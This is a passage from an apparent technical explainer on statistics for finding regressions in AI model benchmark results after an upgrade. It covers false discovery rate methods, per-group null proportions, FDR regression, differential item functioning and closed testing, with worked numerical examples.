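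The average z-value is a poor test statistic when a group contains both gains and losses. A model that leans towards "Yes" may lose on half of a task's items and gain on the other half, leaving the average near zero. Efron and Tibshirani prefer the *maxmean*, which averages the positive and negative z-values separately, counting the others as zero each time, and takes the average that is larger in absolute value. An evaluator looking for regressions could use only the negative average.

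The number of runs limits how many groups an evaluator can test. Eight paired runs allow 256 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/256, or 0.0039. With 14 subjects and a 5% FDR, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for a single subject is 0.0036, so the evaluator could not report even the clearest loss in one subject unless at least one other subject also had a very small p-value.

### Letting the share of unchanged items vary

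An item's group can also help the evaluator estimate whether that item changed. The two-groups model normally uses one null proportion, π0, for all items, but an upgrade may change 30% of the chemistry items and 2% of the history items. An evaluator who uses a single π0 will then be too reluctant to report chemistry items as changed and too ready to report history items.

Efron's earlier example, in which a prior suspicion lowered one gene's local false discovery rate from 0.40 to 0.069, comes from a formula that also works for items. Let π0(i) be the prior probability that item i is unchanged. Then

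fdrᵢ(z) = fdr(z) × rᵢ / (1 − (1 − rᵢ) × fdr(z))

where rᵢ is the item's prior odds of being unchanged divided by the average odds:

rᵢ = [π0(i)/(1 − π0(i))] / [π0/(1 − π0)]

Suppose 90% of all items are unchanged, and one item has a local rate of 0.40. Before the evaluation, the developers changed how the model handles dates and gave this date item only a 50% chance of being unchanged. Its prior odds of being unchanged are 1 and the average odds are 9, so rᵢ = 1/9. The adjusted rate is 0.40 × 0.111 / (1 − 0.889 × 0.40) = 0.044/0.644 = 0.069, which is well below the 0.2 cutoff for reporting. An item in an area the developers left alone, with a 99% chance of being unchanged, would go from 0.40 to 0.88.

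The evaluator must set these probabilities before seeing the results. They must also average to the overall π0, so the evaluator can only suspect some items more by suspecting others less.

Fitting the model separately to each group avoids guessing. In the brain data, the combined Benjamini-Hochberg analysis flagged 198 locations, 9 of them in the back half. Separate analyses flagged 281 in the front half and none in the back. According to Efron, separate analyses at the same FDR don't inflate the overall rate if each group has a reasonable number of cases beyond its cutoff. Applying the Bonferroni correction separately to each half at the same level would double its error rate.

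Estimates for single subjects are less precise. Efron suggests that an estimate of the false discovery rate needs about ten cases beyond the cutoff to be accurate to within about 30%. If 1% of cases pass the cutoff, that requires about 1,000 cases. Counts of regressed items also become less precise. If we scale down from the 6,000-item evaluation, a subject with 250 items would have about 15 regressed items, with a standard deviation of about 11.

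For small groups, Efron keeps the combined fit and adjusts it:

fdr for the group = combined fdr × (group's share of null cases at z) / (group's share of all cases at z)

Suppose chemistry makes up 5% of an evaluation but 15% of the items with z-values near −2.5, where the combined rate is 0.40. If chemistry's share of the unchanged items is also 5%, the rate for a chemistry item there is 0.40 × 5/15 = 0.13. In Efron's simulation with a group of 50 among 5,000 cases, the group's estimate was 1.6 times as variable as the combined one on a logarithmic scale, while a separate fit would have been about ten times as variable. The method assumes that the group has the same null distribution as the other items, so its estimate would be misleading if a prompt lowered all the chemistry scores.

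*False discovery rate regression* handles several characteristics at once. In the version by Scott, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *False discovery rate regression*, the chance that case i changed is

1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …)))

where the x's could be an item's subject, length and difficulty. The program first estimates the distribution of z-values for changed cases, ignoring these characteristics. It then alternates between calculating each case's probability of having changed and refitting the β's to those probabilities, until they settle. Adding up the probabilities within a subject estimates how many of its items changed. Scott and colleagues used the method to find neurons that fire together in a monkey's visual cortex, where nearby neurons are likelier to do so, and it detected about 50% more pairs than a standard analysis.

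The method's main weakness for model upgrades is that it uses one distribution of z-values for all changed items. It can show that chemistry items changed more often than history items, but not that chemistry got worse while history improved. That would require separate groups for gains and losses. The evaluator should also judge difficulty by other models' scores, as Toloka did.

### Differential item functioning

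Educational testers have long looked for questions on which two groups of students with the same overall ability perform differently. They call this *differential item functioning* (DIF). If boys and girls with equal mathematics scores get different results on a question about baseball, the question may measure knowledge of baseball as well as mathematics.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse dangerous requests. They sorted models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models within each band. A handful of items still favoured one developer. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched models on narrower scores, such as refusal of copyright requests. Several flagged items may therefore have reflected a single difference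 between the developers across a whole category, although the researchers note that they can't tell from the data.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found much more DIF between translations of the same questions. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, and 32% of those in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, behaved differently from their English versions after matching. Translations of one problem are therefore not exact copies of one item, and an upgrade could make a model worse at some of them and not others.

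DIF can also affect which of two models appears better. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, estimated how strongly each item favoured particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen, after allowing for many kinds of ability. They then rescored models on the half of the items with the least DIF, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. On four of five benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other. Random halves with the same mix typically reversed 11% to 25%. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the two rates were about equal. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, and Zheng and Yang caution that DIF does not prove an item is unfair.

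DIF and regression are different. Suppose an upgrade raises overall ability enough that an item's pass probability should rise from 0.50 to 0.62. If the probability stays at 0.50, the item shows DIF but has not regressed. If overall ability instead falls by the same amount and the probability drops to 0.38, as expected, the item has regressed without showing DIF. Like an empirical null, DIF measures departures from the general trend and misses a uniform loss. It is also designed for groups of many test-takers, whereas 50 trials of one model are repeated measurements of a single test-taker.

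### Groups chosen after seeing the results

Evaluators often notice a pattern only after reading the failures, for example that many regressed items involve dates. An ordinary test of the date items would then be misleading, because some of the hundreds of possible groupings will look bad by chance.

One solution is to look for patterns in some runs and test them in others. Splitting eight paired runs in half leaves too few for the test, because four pairs allow only 16 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least five pairs.

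Goeman and Solari (2012), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, offer an alternative that uses all the data. The analyst picks any group, even after studying the results, and the method returns an upper limit on how many cases in it are false alarms. The limits hold for all possible groups at once, so choosing the worst-looking one does no harm. The method, *closed testing*, works as follows for regressions:

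1. For every possible set of items, test the hypothesis that no item in the set got worse.
2. Reject a set's hypothesis only if the test rejects it for that set and for every larger set that contains it.
3. In the chosen group, find the largest subset whose hypothesis survives. At most that many items in the group did not regress, so the rest did.

Suppose an evaluation has only three items, each with a z-value of −1.5 and independent noise. Adding the z-values in a subset and dividing by the square root of the number of items gives −2.60 for all three items and −2.12 for each pair, both beyond the one-sided 5% cutoff of −1.645. No single item passes the cutoff, so the largest subset that the test doesn't reject has one item. The evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that at least two of the three items regressed, but can't tell which ones.

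Larger evaluations have too many sets to test one by one, so Goeman and Solari suggest shortcuts. The guarantee also requires a valid test for each set. If the items share noise, summing z-values as if they were independent is not a valid test, so the evaluator should shuffle whole runs instead.

The limits are conservative because they cover every possible group. *Combining Partial True Discovery Guarantee Procedures* (Xu, Solari and Goeman, 2024) describes a method that lets the analyst name some groups in advance, which increases power for those groups and reduces it for the rest. A developer could name the subjects and answer formats that the retraining was most likely to affect, and still get a valid lower bound for an unexpected group such as the date items.
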